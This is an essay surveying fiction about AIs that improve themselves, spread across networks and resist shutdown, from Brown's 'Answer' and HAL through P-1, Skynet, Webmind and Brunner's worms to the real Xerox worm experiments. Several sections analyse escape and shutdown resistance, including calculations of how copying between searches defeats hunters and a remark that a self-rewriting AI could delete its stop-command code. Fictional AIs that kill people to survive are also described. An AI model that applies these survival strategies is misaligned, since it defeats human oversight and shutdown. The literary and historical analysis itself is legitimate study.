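# Fiction about a self-improving AI that spreads across the world's computers and cannot be shut down

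## From one machine to a worldwide network

Since the 1950s, writers and film-makers have repeatedly told stories about an artificial intelligence that improves itself, spreads through the world's computers and survives every attempt to turn it off. These three features distinguish it from other fictional machines that take power from people. Stories about machines taking power from people go back at least to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), and many of them don't involve a computer network.

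*Self-improvement* means that an AI rewrites or retrains itself to become more capable, which makes it better at the next round of improvement. In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the computer that serves a lunar colony becomes conscious after people repeatedly extend it. This is not self-improvement, because people made the computer more capable.

A *distributed AI* runs on many machines in many places. It may be a *replicated AI*, which consists of many complete copies that can each carry on alone, or a *split AI*, which is one mind divided over many machines. The Solid State Entity in David Zindell's novel *Neverness* is an extreme example of a split AI, a processor made up of some ten thousand moon-sized units. The difference matters to anyone trying to destroy the AI, because wrecking one machine removes part of a split AI's mind but only a spare copy of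 a replicated AI. Either kind may also have a *core*, a place or component whose destruction would end the AI.

*Shutdown* means stopping every running copy of an AI and preventing its restart. *Containment* means keeping an AI within the machines and permissions its makers chose. One can fail without the other. A *rogue AI*, one acting outside the control of the people responsible for it, may still run only on machines in a single room, where it can be unplugged.

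Many famous works have only two of the three features. The defence computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) outgrows its design and defeats its makers, but everyone knows where it is. Domino, in Algis Budrys's *Michaelmas* (1976), grows from a program for getting free telephone calls into the overseer of the world's network, but Budrys treats its rule as possibly a good thing rather than a menace to be switched off. The third combination, a distributed AI that nobody can stop but that doesn't improve itself, is the oldest of these.

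### A machine with an off switch

By 1951, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, had considered turning off thinking machines to control them. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes him supposing that people might keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", and adding that we should still feel greatly humbled. But in another text that year, Turing wrote that at some stage we would have to expect the machines to take control (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

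In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), Stanley Kubrick's film and Arthur C. Clarke's novel, the spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, resists being shut down but can still be switched off. Two astronauts, Bowman and Poole, come to doubt HAL after it reports a fault that seems not to exist, and in the film HAL reads their lips as they discuss disconnecting it. HAL kills Poole outside the ship, cuts off the hibernating crew members' life support and locks Bowman out. Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock, climbs into a crawlspace full of computer modules and disconnects them one by one. HAL's mind gradually fails, and it sings "Daisy Bell" before it stops.

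HAL controls nearly everything aboard and has no scruples, but it loses because all its thinking happens in a space that a man can enter. Mission Control's other HAL 9000 computers on Earth are separate machines, and the ship's HAL cannot continue running on them. By the definition above, though, Bowman only half shuts HAL down, because in Clarke's sequel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982) HAL's creator travels to the abandoned ship and restarts the computer.

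### Every computer behind one switch

Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), a story of less than a page and a half, presented the opposite case fourteen years before the film. An engineer named Dwar Ev solders the last connection in a circuit that will join the giant computers of ninety-six billion planets into one machine. After he throws the switch, a colleague asks the machine whether there is a God, a question no single computer has been able to answer. It replies, "Yes, now there is a God." Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

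Bowman can pull the modules out of one ship's computer, but nobody could do that on ninety-six billion planets, so Dwar Ev reaches for a different kind of off switch. Opening it would have left every computer running but cut the links between them, making each one as limited as it had been that morning. Brown's machine is a split AI whose mind depends on the connection, and the switch is its core. Spreading the AI out has therefore not yet made it unstoppable. As he leaps for the switch, Dwar Ev is closer to ending his machine than Bowman is when he is locked outside his ship. Lightning stops him, and Brown doesn't explain how a computer can command lightning. The joke hardly needs an explanation, since the machine has just announced that it is God. A writer who wants the same ending without a miracle has to give a practical reason why the switch is missing, useless or out of reach.

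Brown's machine does not improve itself either; its intelligence comes from connecting computers together. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the standard reference work on the genre, treats "Answer" as a classic example of AI as an emergent phenomenon, meaning a mind that appears once a data-processing system becomes complex enough. Heinlein's lunar computer becomes conscious in much the same way. The best-known argument about a machine that deliberately makes itself more intelligent comes from a mathematician.

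### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War. In 1965 he published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and one passage of it, which Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes among many others, contains the whole argument:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
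2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

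The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. The third step yields one improvement, or at most a series of them, and a series of improvements need not lead to an explosion. If each machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the machine after fifty rounds is about 117 times as capable as the first. But if the easy gains come first, so that the first redesign adds 10% of the original capability, the second 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never reaches 20%. Good's premises do not establish which of these cases would hold, and he asserts the fourth step with the word "unquestionably" instead of arguing for it.

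Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had considered the objection that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and thought it "odds on" that it did not. He added that a brain above a certain size might run into unsolvable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can. The essay also describes a route to an intelligence explosion. Researchers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to match a human baby, and a little more to match the baby Newton. They educate this last machine, teach it how it is built and ask it to design a far larger and more economical one. Good recognised that a selfish machine might not care to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

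Before he wrote the proviso about control, Good (1959) had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that the outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Quotations of the 1965 passage sometimes omit the proviso, and one on Gizmodo stops just before "provided". The sentences that follow it, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, are omitted even more often. In them Good, who did not claim to have introduced the idea to novelists, found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and remarked that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

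Good also came close to the idea of an AI distributed across many computers. In the 1962 essay he expected the machines to communicate so that they could act as one, and whether there was one machine or several would become a matter of definition. If America and Russia built the first two, he thought the machines would presumably decide to connect themselves, possibly by satellite, and he welcomed this as a possible route to world government. Within five years writers were using the same merger for horror. Jones joined an American and a Soviet defence computer in *Colossus*, and in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) the American, Russian and Chinese war computers fuse into one mind that kills all but five human beings. These writers need not have read Good, since the Cold War would have suggested the plot by itself.

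None of this explains why an ultraintelligent machine could not be switched off. Good supplied the first feature of the fictional AI and sketched the second, but he left the third as a condition that somebody would have to meet.

### From mainframe to cloud

Where fiction places the machine has mostly depended on the computers of the author's time. The first electronic computers filled rooms, and Franklin (2000), in *Computers in Fiction*, argues that this is why fictional computers were colossal, sometimes with one central machine doing the computing for a whole society. His examples include Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), in which the name of the ruling computer, EPICAC XIV, plays on the real ENIAC and UNIVAC. Writers were slow to stop relying on the hardware they knew, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* notes a book by John Wyndham, first published in 1959, in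 which programs still come on packs of punched cards in 2044.

The telephone system was the first worldwide network available to writers, and Clarke used it in "Dial F for Frankenstein", which appeared in *Playboy* in January 1964 or January 1965 (the encyclopedia's two entries disagree). By the time of Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), computers had begun to connect to one another over telephone lines. William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) placed AIs in cyberspace well before most of its readers had a networked computer, and by *Terminator 3* (2003) film-makers could assume that their audience used the internet every day.

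Peter Watts's novel *Echopraxia* (2014) is a good marker of the move to the cloud, where programs run on rented machines in distant data centres. The fan-written wiki TV Tropes describes one of the novel's characters as a "cloudkiller", whose job was to shut down AI networks that had grown too clever. The two latest *Mission: Impossible* films (2023 and 2025) brought an AI that runs across computer networks to a mass audience.

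Some stories don't fit this sequence. In "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), written when hardly any electronic computers existed, Will F. Jenkins, better known as Murray Leinster, put a screen and keyboard in every home and linked them to central stores of knowledge. One of the home machines starts acting on its own initiative, which Leinster treats as comedy. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), a single machine looks after the whole human race and carries its conversations, and the catastrophe comes when it breaks down. The single machine also remained in use after networks had appeared in fiction. HAL, which has a room that Bowman climbs into, reached the cinema in 1968, after Clarke had published his story about the telephone network.

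### How common the figure is

Nobody seems to have counted how common these stories are. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that revolutions against a ruling mechanical mind have long been commonplace, and that by the later twentieth century machine self-awareness had become so familiar that novelists had to complicate it. Its editors know the field well, but their theme entries list examples and give no proportions.

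The Theme Ontology project, which tags stories by theme, lists 60 stories under its *AI risk to civilization theme*. It defines the theme as AI taking control of a world from its inhabitants, which covers Forster's machine, the android David of *Alien: Covenant* with his engineered pathogen, and a television episode in which cats and robots rise up together. The project's tags record what happens in a story more readily than where the AI runs. Those for *Terminator 3*, for example, include nuclear holocaust, time travel and a shapeshifter. The catalogue also doesn't cover the whole genre, since its *artificial intelligence theme*, which should be one of the broadest, lists only eight stories.

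Academic surveys have larger samples but address other questions. Peiro, Loup and Aroles found 113 films dealing with AI on the Internet Movie Database and studied their politics and symbolism. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, sorted 300 works, some of them non-fiction, by the hopes and fears in them. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) analysed 115 fictional AIs in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, but they chose them partly for their diversity, so the sample cannot be used to estimate frequency. The biggest collection, *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), sorts 13,058 moments from 783 works by why an AI or robot made a bad decision.

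*Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) reports a study by Saffari and colleagues of the 134 most highly rated science-fiction films, in which 74 of the 108 AI robots had a humanoid shape, and so a body that people could attack. The study covered robots, so it would have tended to miss AIs without bodies. Its result still fits poorly with the claim in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) that most shows about AI failure follow the *Terminator* pattern, in which a massive AI becomes self-aware and attacks humanity. That paper gives no count to support the claim. Estimating how many stories feature an AI that improves itself, spreads across the world's computers and cannot be shut down would require a sample chosen without regard to whether the stories include one, and readers who checked each story for all three features.

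## No single machine to destroy

An AI with no central core doesn't need HAL's locked doors or Brown's lightning to protect it. The heroes can have explosives and the help of the AI's maker and still have no single machine to destroy. How much this protects the AI depends on whether it is copied in full to many computers or split among them, and writers are often vague about which they mean.

### A thousand copies or a thousand pieces

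Suppose an AI occupies 1,000 computers and people destroy 990 of them. If each computer held a complete copy, any of the ten remaining copies can keep running. If the AI was a single mind split equally across all the computers, only 1% of it is left. A brain can keep working after losing some tissue, and perhaps a split AI could too, but it could hardly keep working after losing 99% of itself.

A split AI can also be far larger than any one computer could hold, and it remains one mind with one set of memories. But copies that have run separately for a month have had different experiences and may no longer want the same things. They can stay synchronized by exchanging messages, but those messages may also lead anyone who has found one copy to the others.

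In fiction the AI often has a single will and the combined power of all its machines, yet any part that survives turns out to be the whole AI. Real storage systems partly achieve this by spreading data over many machines with enough redundancy that any group of a certain size can rebuild everything. But for any five of the 1,000 computers to be enough, each must hold at least a fifth of the mind. If each holds only a hundredth, at least 100 must survive, so the ten left in the example can't rebuild it. An AI that needs the capacity of hundreds of machines therefore can't also survive on any one of them.

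### "Dial F for Frankenstein"

The AI in Clarke's story about the telephone system has no core because it is a network that already covers the world. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction is inconsistent about the story's date, and other sources also disagree. Gunawardene (2008), in *Internet Society interviews the web's inspiration, Arthur C Clarke*, gives 1964. Darlington (2021), in *Book Review*, gives January 1965, and Williams, in *Menace of the Machine*, gives 1965 without a month, but both are reviewing the same anthology, so they are barely independent sources. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* gives 1961, which none of the others supports. January 1965 is the most likely date. A magazine with that date would normally have gone on sale in December 1964, which may explain the 1964 date.

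For most of the story, engineers discuss the strange things that have happened since satellites linked the world's telephone systems, beginning with the moment when every telephone rang at once. The network has more switches than the human brain has neurons, which Clarke puts at fifteen billion (the usual estimate is now about 86 billion), and it has become conscious. It behaves like a newborn baby, causes chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems, and prevents people from turning it off. Darlington finds the story little more than an argument leading up to that point.

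Clarke's AI is spread across telephone exchanges, none of which can think on its own. Like Brown's machine, it exists only because its parts were connected, so cutting the satellite links should return the world to separate telephone systems. The engineers can work this out because the links are new and the trouble began with them. But nobody in the 1960s could visit a satellite to switch it off, so the command would have to go by radio, through the communications system that has just woken up. Clarke thus gives a practical reason why the AI can't be shut down, where Brown used a bolt of lightning.

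The reason is incomplete. Satellites are useless without ground stations, and nothing in the premise stops somebody from driving to one and cutting its power cables. Clarke's network would have to win before enough people thought of that, or defend the stations with the military systems it has seized. The engineers' delay in understanding what is happening protects the network more than its lack of a core does.

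### *The Adolescence of P-1*

On the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group, a professional body for people who run networks, one member called Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* the only such book they could remember in which the network itself is a major character. Another replied with Clarke's story and a line about the telephone bell having tolled for the human race. Ryan's novel explains much more carefully than Clarke's story how an AI comes to be everywhere.

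In 1974 Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, writes a program for breaking into IBM mainframes. He calls it The System, and it works in a cycle:

1. It follows any telecommunications link it can find to another computer.
2. It tries to break in, and remembers failed attempts so as to do better next time.
3. When it succeeds, it sets aside some of that computer's memory under the name P-1.
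4. It copies itself there, along with everything it has learned so far, and starts again.

John Brunner described a self-copying program in *The Shockwave Rider* two years before Ryan's book came out. In Ryan's book, the university detects The System and expels Gregory. He then rents time on commercial computers and adds features to hide The System. When he sees that it has begun to spread, he sends a second program to kill it. The System stops answering him, and he assumes it is dead.

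Three years later P-1 contacts Gregory at work. It now occupies about 20,000 mainframes, almost every computer in the United States, and speaks fluent English. It explains that the two aims he gave it, finding more resources and avoiding detection, were similar enough to hunger and fear for a mind to develop from them.

Ryan's figures show how P-1 is distributed. It controls 5,800 megabytes of memory in all, an average of 0.29 megabytes per machine, so no ordinary mainframe can hold its mind unless that mind is tiny. Every infected machine gets its own copy of the program that breaks into computers, but the mind that talks to Gregory must be split among machines. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Ryan, Thomas J* describes the network as one of "slaved versions of itself", which suggests complete but subordinate copies. In that case, a master copy somewhere would be P-1's core.

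P-1 then tries, on its own initiative, to acquire a core. It has learned that power failures and people can hurt it, and it has heard of an experimental memory called Crysto, which is faster than what it has and big enough to hold the entire networked program. It gives Gregory money to develop a four-gigabyte unit. It also wants to get into Pi-Delta, a heavily guarded government computer installation that can run for long periods without outside supplies. Moving into one place would spare P-1 the delays of communicating with itself over telephone lines. But it would also give its enemies a single place to attack, however well protected.

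A naval investigator traces the intrusion to Gregory. P-1 judges the investigator dangerous and kills him by altering a flight controller's screen so that his plane crashes. The military decide that P-1 is unstable and attack Pi-Delta. P-1 tries to escape over microwave links, but the attackers destroy the antennas. Soldiers reach the computer room and kill Gregory when he tries to stop them from planting explosives. P-1 sets off its own remaining charges, destroying everything in the building. Months later Gregory's widow, Linda, types "p 1" at a terminal in Waterloo, and the machine prints "OOLCAY ITAY", Pig Latin for "cool it".

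That ending works as a surprise, but it is inconsistent with P-1's earlier fight for its life. P-1 can't have needed the microwave links if it was already safely spread over the country's mainframes, and if its mind had really moved into Pi-Delta, it should have died there. Readers can suppose that part of it got out before the antennas fell, or that old copies of The System survived on other mainframes and grew again. But a program grown from those copies would be P-1's descendant and might not remember Linda.

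### *Terminator 3*

In Jonathan Mostow's *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), the heroes spend much of the film trying to reach a core that doesn't exist. Skynet is a military AI that the US Air Force has developed but not yet put in charge of anything. McInnes (2019) writes in *The Future of War* that Robert Brewster, the general responsible, holds back because he isn't confident that people understand the system well enough to give it access to nuclear weapons. When a computer virus invades servers around the world, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff presses him to let Skynet deal with it, and he gives in without knowing that Skynet is the virus.

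The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction and McInnes, an officer in the Royal Australian Air Force, both treat the virus as a trick that Skynet plays on the military to gain autonomy. The plot would also work if the virus were Skynet itself, seen from outside as it spread and became self-aware. In either case, containment has failed and Skynet already has the world's computers before the general's decision gives it the weapons.

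A robot from the future mortally wounds General Brewster, who sends his daughter Kate and John Connor, the future leader of the human resistance, to Crystal Peak, a facility inside a mountain in the Sierra Nevada. John believes Skynet's core is there. They find a fallout shelter for government officials, with equipment too old to be any use against Skynet. Brewster has lied to them so that they will be underground when the missiles fall. In his closing narration, John explains that Skynet had spread to millions of ordinary computers in places such as offices and dormitories, and had no core to shut down.

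The twist depends on an audience that has seen many control rooms blow up. McInnes calls the quest futile because Skynet is "everywhere and nowhere", and because it can immediately use anything it learns in one place everywhere else, while people learn far more slowly. Being spread out and sharing knowledge instantly are a familiar combination of advantages. But a mind that shares every lesson instantly is always using the connections between its computers, and could lose those connections, even though millions of office computers sound like millions of copies, any of which could carry on.

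Skynet's first act is to start a nuclear war. Phil Watts (2003), writing on a website that collects mistakes in films, objected that Skynet "actually committed suicide", since destroying the major cities destroys the computers it runs on. The same page has a reply, under the same name, that bombing cities would destroy many computers but not all, and that Skynet could still run on the millions that remained.

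The reply is correct for a replicated AI, with a copy on each machine, as long as the machines have electricity. It is much weaker for a split AI. Bombing the cities would destroy a large part of the AI, along with many of the cables and exchanges that connected the surviving computers in small towns and military bases. Even a replicated Skynet would soon need power stations and somebody to repair them. The best defence of the plot is that Skynet has taken control of the military's automated weapons and could hold some well-protected sites with its own generators. But its survival would then depend on sites that a resistance army can find, so the bombing would have left it with something like a core.

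Its motive also becomes harder to understand. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet launches the missiles after its operators try to switch it off. In the third film, by John's account, nobody can switch it off, so by attacking it risks much of itself to remove a threat that hardly exists.

### The chance of finding every copy

A short calculation shows why people might still despair of destroying a replicated AI. Suppose that there are 1,000 complete copies, that hunters have a 0.99 probability of finding and destroying each one, and that the searches are independent, so that success or failure with one copy makes no difference to the others. The probability of finding them all is

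0.99^1000 ≈ 0.000043,

or about 0.004%, roughly one chance in 23,000. On average ten copies escape, and one is enough. With only 69 copies the hunters' chance is already down to a half. For a 99% chance of clearing all 1,000, they could afford to miss only about one copy in 100,000.

The same hunters would almost certainly stop an AI that was split across the 1,000 computers and needed all its pieces, because they would have to find only one of them. Backups would help little. If the AI had 100 pieces and ten computers held each piece, the chance of destroying all ten holders of a given piece would be 0.99^10, or about 90%. The hunters should expect to wipe out about 90 of the 100 pieces completely.

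For the replicated AI, however, the figure of 0.004% applies only if the hunters search once. If they search again, independently and with the same success rate, each copy has a 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 probability of escaping both searches. The chance that no copy survives is then 0.9999^1000, about 90%, and a third search raises it to 99.9%. To survive persistent hunters, the AI has to copy itself between searches. If the ten survivors become 1,000 again before the next search, the hunters are back to one chance in 23,000. The AI's survival therefore depends more on how fast it can copy itself than on how many copies it started with.

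The other weak point is the assumption that the copies' fates are independent, because copies of one program have the same flaws. Suppose the hunters have a 30% chance of discovering a flaw that lets them disable every copy at once, perhaps through a software update that all the infected machines install automatically. Their chance of complete success is then at least 30%, about 7,000 times the original figure, whether the AI has a thousand copies or a million. In the extreme case, either all the copies survive or none do. Each copy still has a 99% chance of destruction, as in the original calculation, but the chance of destroying all 1,000 is also 99%.

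A patch that reaches every copy can also help the AI. If its copies share what they learn, as McInnes supposes Skynet's do, the first ones the hunters find can warn the others, and one patch can then fix the flaw in all of them. Suppose this cuts the hunters' success rate in the second search from 99% to 50%. A copy now escapes both searches with probability 0.005, and the chance of clearing all 1,000 after two searches falls from 90% to about 0.7%. An AI that can rewrite itself might also make its copies different, so that no flaw is common to all of them. It could then no longer fix them all with one patch, and would have a thousand different programs to maintain.

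### The WWW trilogy

The friendly AI in Robert J. Sawyer's WWW trilogy, *Wake* (2009), *Watch* (2010) and *Wonder* (2011), has this kind of shared weakness. The attempt to destroy it is the main danger in the story, and the reader is meant to hope that nobody exploits the weakness. Earlier fiction also had friendly network minds, such as Jane, the well-meaning intelligence in the communications network of Orson Scott Card's *Speaker for the Dead*. Jane was among the suggestions when merocet (2006), in *Help me find an old sci-fi short story*, asked an internet forum to identify a half-remembered tale of a telephone system that comes to life.

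Sawyer's AI, Webmind, arises by accident on the internet. Data travels in packets, and each packet carries a counter that goes down by one at every router it passes. Routers discard packets whose counters have run out, so that lost packets don't circulate for ever. Sawyer imagines that some packets have faulty counters that never run out. Enormous numbers of them accumulate, and the patterns among them become a mind. Webmind is a split AI with no home machine, because it exists in the traffic. Caitlin Decter, a blind teenager in Waterloo, discovers it when an implant meant to give her sight also lets her see the structure of the web, and she helps to educate it. Webmind repays people by getting rid of spam and working on a cure for cancer.

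In *Wake*, the first people to damage Webmind don't know that it exists. The Chinese government cuts the country's internet off from the rest of the world to conceal a massacre, and this splits the growing mind in two. Both halves survive, and each becomes aware of something other than itself, which helps Webmind to become conscious. Cutting the connections would have ended Brown's machine as a single mind and should have ended Clarke's, but a split AI whose parts are large enough may become two AIs.

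In *Watch*, an American security agency works out what Webmind is made of and tries to destroy it. The faulty counters that keep Webmind's packets alive also make them recognisable, so a router with the right software can delete them as they pass. Every part of Webmind has this mark and has to travel through routers, so the agency doesn't need to track down each part. If enough routers had this software, Webmind's lack of a core would not protect it. Webmind survives with the help of Caitlin and others who take its side, but in *Wonder* some people in the Pentagon still want to erase it.

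The chief of these enemies, Colonel Peyton Hume, argues that people must destroy Webmind while they still can, because it is becoming more capable and its good behaviour so far does not guarantee good behaviour later. Sawyer lets Webmind narrate parts of the books, so readers know its intentions and can see that Hume is wrong. Hume can judge Webmind only by what it tells people and how it has behaved, and a hostile AI like Skynet could say and do the same things while biding its time.

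## The AI as worm, virus and retrovirus

An AI that replaces its lost copies faster than people can destroy them behaves like an infection. Novelists wrote about infectious programs several years before they made one intelligent, and they took most of their vocabulary from biology. A *worm* is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a host file. A *computer virus* spreads by inserting itself into other programs, and runs whenever they run. Writers use these words loosely, and the AI in the latest *Mission: Impossible* films is a "digital parasite".

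### Gerrold's VIRUS

David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) is about a conscious computer that fights to avoid being turned off, and the psychologist who has guided it from childhood to adulthood. HARLIE is not an infection. The infectious program comes up in conversation, when one character reminds another of a program called VIRUS, which can run on any computer with an automatic telephone dialler:

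1. It dials numbers at random until another computer answers.
2. It reprograms that computer with a VIRUS program of its own.
3. It erases itself from the first computer.
4. The new VIRUS starts dialling.

In this form, VIRUS moves between computers without copying itself, so only one ever exists. Even so, the speaker remembers that it was hell to get out of the system, perhaps because it would have left each computer before anyone looked there. The programmer who wrote VIRUS also wrote and sold a cure called VACCINE.

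It is uncertain whether Gerrold was the first to write about such a program. Bellovin (2003), in *Re: Bell Labs or Microsoft security?*, credited Gerrold rather than John Brunner because Gerrold's novel came out three years earlier. But May (1994), in *Brunner vs. Gerrold on "worms" and "viruses"*, recalled interviews in which Gerrold said the virus section had been cut from the 1972 edition. May thought that later printings had restored some of it after Brunner's book made the subject popular. He warned that his memory might be faulty.

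The Oxford English Dictionary's first example of the computing sense of "virus" is Gerrold's, according to *Antedating of "Computer Virus"*, a message to a mailing list about the history of words. This doesn't settle the matter, since a later printing could carry the same copyright date. The same message quotes a 1964 North Carolina newspaper report in which the reporter hoped a payroll computer's "virus" had gone, but meant only a breakdown. In any case, Gregory Benford has an earlier claim than either novelist. Mullins (2019), in *Antedating "virus" of the computer type*, quotes Benford's story "The Scarred Man", from the May 1970 issue of *Venture*, in which a man called Sapiro has a program he calls VIRUS.

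### Brunner's tapeworm

Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) is the source of the claim that nobody can kill such a program. Its hero, Nick Haflinger, has run away from a secret government school for gifted children. One data network connects all of his America, and he can program it from a push-button telephone to give himself a new identity whenever his pursuers get close. Johnson points out in *Computer fugitive* that the most advanced real network at the time was ARPANET, the American research network that came before the internet.

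Brunner modelled his "tapeworm" on the parasite, which has a head and a long train of segments. If somebody disables a segment, the worm divides and sends a second head to collect a duplicate stored at another station on the network and put it in place. Even the head is replaceable, so the worm has no core. Haflinger says of his masterpiece that "it can't be killed. It's indefinitely self-perpetuating so long as the net exists."

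Brunner also considered how the authorities might fight back. A worm already protects Hearing Aid, a telephone service where people can talk without the government listening. If anyone attacks it, the worm will scramble the network's traffic. While working for a large company, Haflinger notices that people are making enormous backups of data. He concludes that the authorities are preparing for the network to fail, and that they can safely destroy the worm once they can recover from the damage. So he writes a replacement that they can't remove without dismantling the network.

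The original worm held the network hostage, which works only while its enemies have no backup. The replacement differs in that it is still there after they have recovered. Many later stories about AIs in networks ignore backups, although a competent administrator would first try wiping the computers and restoring clean data.

None of Brunner's worms is an AI. They carry out Haflinger's plans, although the last one adds to itself as it travels, until he no longer knows exactly what it contains. It exposes the government's secrets to everyone on the network, and the reader is meant to be glad that nobody can stop it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the novel as being about a well-meaning technocratic elite that uses computers repressively. Later writers also used the idea of a program that can't be stopped, but made the program the villain.

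In the book, a better programmer can destroy a worm. While Haflinger is posing as the pastor of a church, an enemy releases a worm to cancel the church's utility services, and Haflinger destroys it with another worm.

### The worms at Xerox

John Shoch and Jon Hupp built real worms at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center in California, which had more than 100 Alto computers on one local network. Many stood idle at night, and the two researchers wanted to use them together as one large computer. As Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, explain, each worm consisted of segments on different machines, and it added a segment in four steps:

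1. A segment worked its way up the list of machine numbers, asking each machine whether it was idle.
2. An idle machine, which would normally be running a memory test, answered that it was.
3. The segment asked that machine to restart over the network and to load its new program from the segment.
4. The machine loaded a copy of the worm and became another segment.

The segments then sent one another regular status reports. If one stopped reporting for long enough, the others treated it as dead, and one of them looked for a replacement. With *n* segments, each round of reports took *n*(*n* − 1) messages, or 12 for a worm of four segments and 9,900 for one of 100. Many of the worms had only three or four segments, enough to survive the loss of a machine.

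The simplest worm only kept itself running. Others displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, telephoned people to wake them up, or tested the network connections of as many as 120 machines. Unlike Ryan's P-1, the worms never broke into a computer. An Alto had to accept the request to restart, and the researchers left out the code for using a machine's own disk so that users would not have to worry about their files.

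One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines, and in the morning they found dozens of machines crashed. When somebody restarted the memory test on one of them, the machine counted as idle again, so the worm seized it and it crashed again. They suspected that a copy of the program had been corrupted on its way to another machine and could not start properly. The worm therefore never reached its full size and kept looking for new machines. Nobody could tell where it was still running, and some of the computers were in locked rooms.

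The worm's makers had prepared for something like this. A separate control program sent out a packet telling every segment to stop, and they all did, leaving 100 dead machines around the building. The packet exploited a shared weakness like the one that made Sawyer's Webmind vulnerable, but the makers had built this one in deliberately. They were also lucky that the corrupted copies, which could no longer start properly, still obeyed the command to stop. An error in a different part of the program might have left copies that started properly but ignored the command. An AI that could rewrite itself could get the same result by deleting the code that obeyed the command.

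Shoch and Hupp found another way for a worm to grow too large. If somebody cut the cable between a worm's two segments, each segment treated the other as lost and added a replacement. When the connection came back, there were two worms, much as there are two minds for a time in Sawyer's *Wake*. The researchers made the segments check their information more carefully and wrote a "worm watcher", a program that could shrink or stop any worm that outgrew its limits. After that, the worms ran without trouble until somebody stopped them, one for over a month.

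The Xerox experiments had already begun when a colleague pointed out that Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* was relevant, and Shoch and Hupp had earlier compared such a program to the monster in the film *The Blob*. Brunner gave them a name, two long quotations and a picture of what might go wrong, although they considered his all-powerful tapeworm "quite beyond our current capabilities". They also knew of real predecessors. In 1971 Bob Thomas, an engineer at Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper, a program that moved between computers on ARPANET. A later version by Ray Tomlinson sometimes copied itself, and a second program, Reaper, hunted for the copies and logged them out. Engineers had therefore built both a self-copying program and a way to remove it at about the time that Gerrold was describing them in fiction.

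*The Shockwave Rider* may also have influenced Robert Tappan Morris, the 22-year-old Cornell student whose program brought down about 6,000 computers in November 1988. The Los Angeles Times article *Was Science-Fiction Novel Germ of a Computer Virus?* reported that his mother called it one of the most tattered books in his room. That shows he had read the book, perhaps many times, but not that it gave him the idea. Brunner told the newspaper that the novel couldn't have taught Morris how to do it, though it might have opened his mind to what computers could do to a society.

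### Infections that evolve

P-1 and the Skynet of *Terminator 3* are both infectious programs with minds, but neither story fully explains why programmers can't write a cure. Several other novelists use evolution to explain this, and it can also account for a mind that nobody designed.

Evolution by natural selection needs things that copy themselves, copying errors that later copies inherit, and differences in how well the copies survive. An infectious program can meet all three conditions. Antivirus software then helps to select the programs it can't recognise, because it deletes the others. But random changes to a computer program nearly always break it, as the Xerox researchers found, so a novelist has to assume either an enormous number of copies or a better source of changes than random errors.

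In Peter Watts's novel *Maelstrom* (2001), the internet has become an ecosystem of digital predators and parasites. The SF Encyclopedia's *Watts, Peter* describes him as a marine biologist. In a reader's review, also titled *Watts, Peter*, Carandol explains that viruses, worms and trojans have overrun the internet so badly that people have renamed it Maelstrom, and that some of these programs are becoming intelligent. In an extract on BingeBooks, an official recalls that people trained "smart gels", made of living brain cells, to protect data from such programs. The gels have since caused a disaster of their own.

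The book also has a biological infection, an ancient microbe that could outcompete all other life, which Lenie Clarke has carried ashore from a ruined deep-sea station. Part of the wildlife in the network joins into a colonial organism, made of many smaller ones like a coral, and begins to influence events in Clarke's name without being told to. In an ecosystem of programs that copy themselves, a message can become common just because people and machines pass it on more often than others. If messages about Clarke spread well, programs that carry them will multiply, whether or not any of them understands who she is. This makes the superorganism hard to bargain with, since it may have no aim that anyone could satisfy.

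In Edward M. Lerner's *Fools' Experiments* (2008), researchers breed artificial life in a laboratory they think is secure, but it escapes onto the internet, where ordinary security software cannot stop it. Its evolution depends less on luck than in Watts's *Maelstrom*, because people select the most capable programs in each generation. The researchers also have a chance to contain it that nobody has in *Maelstrom*, since it starts in a single laboratory that could be disconnected.

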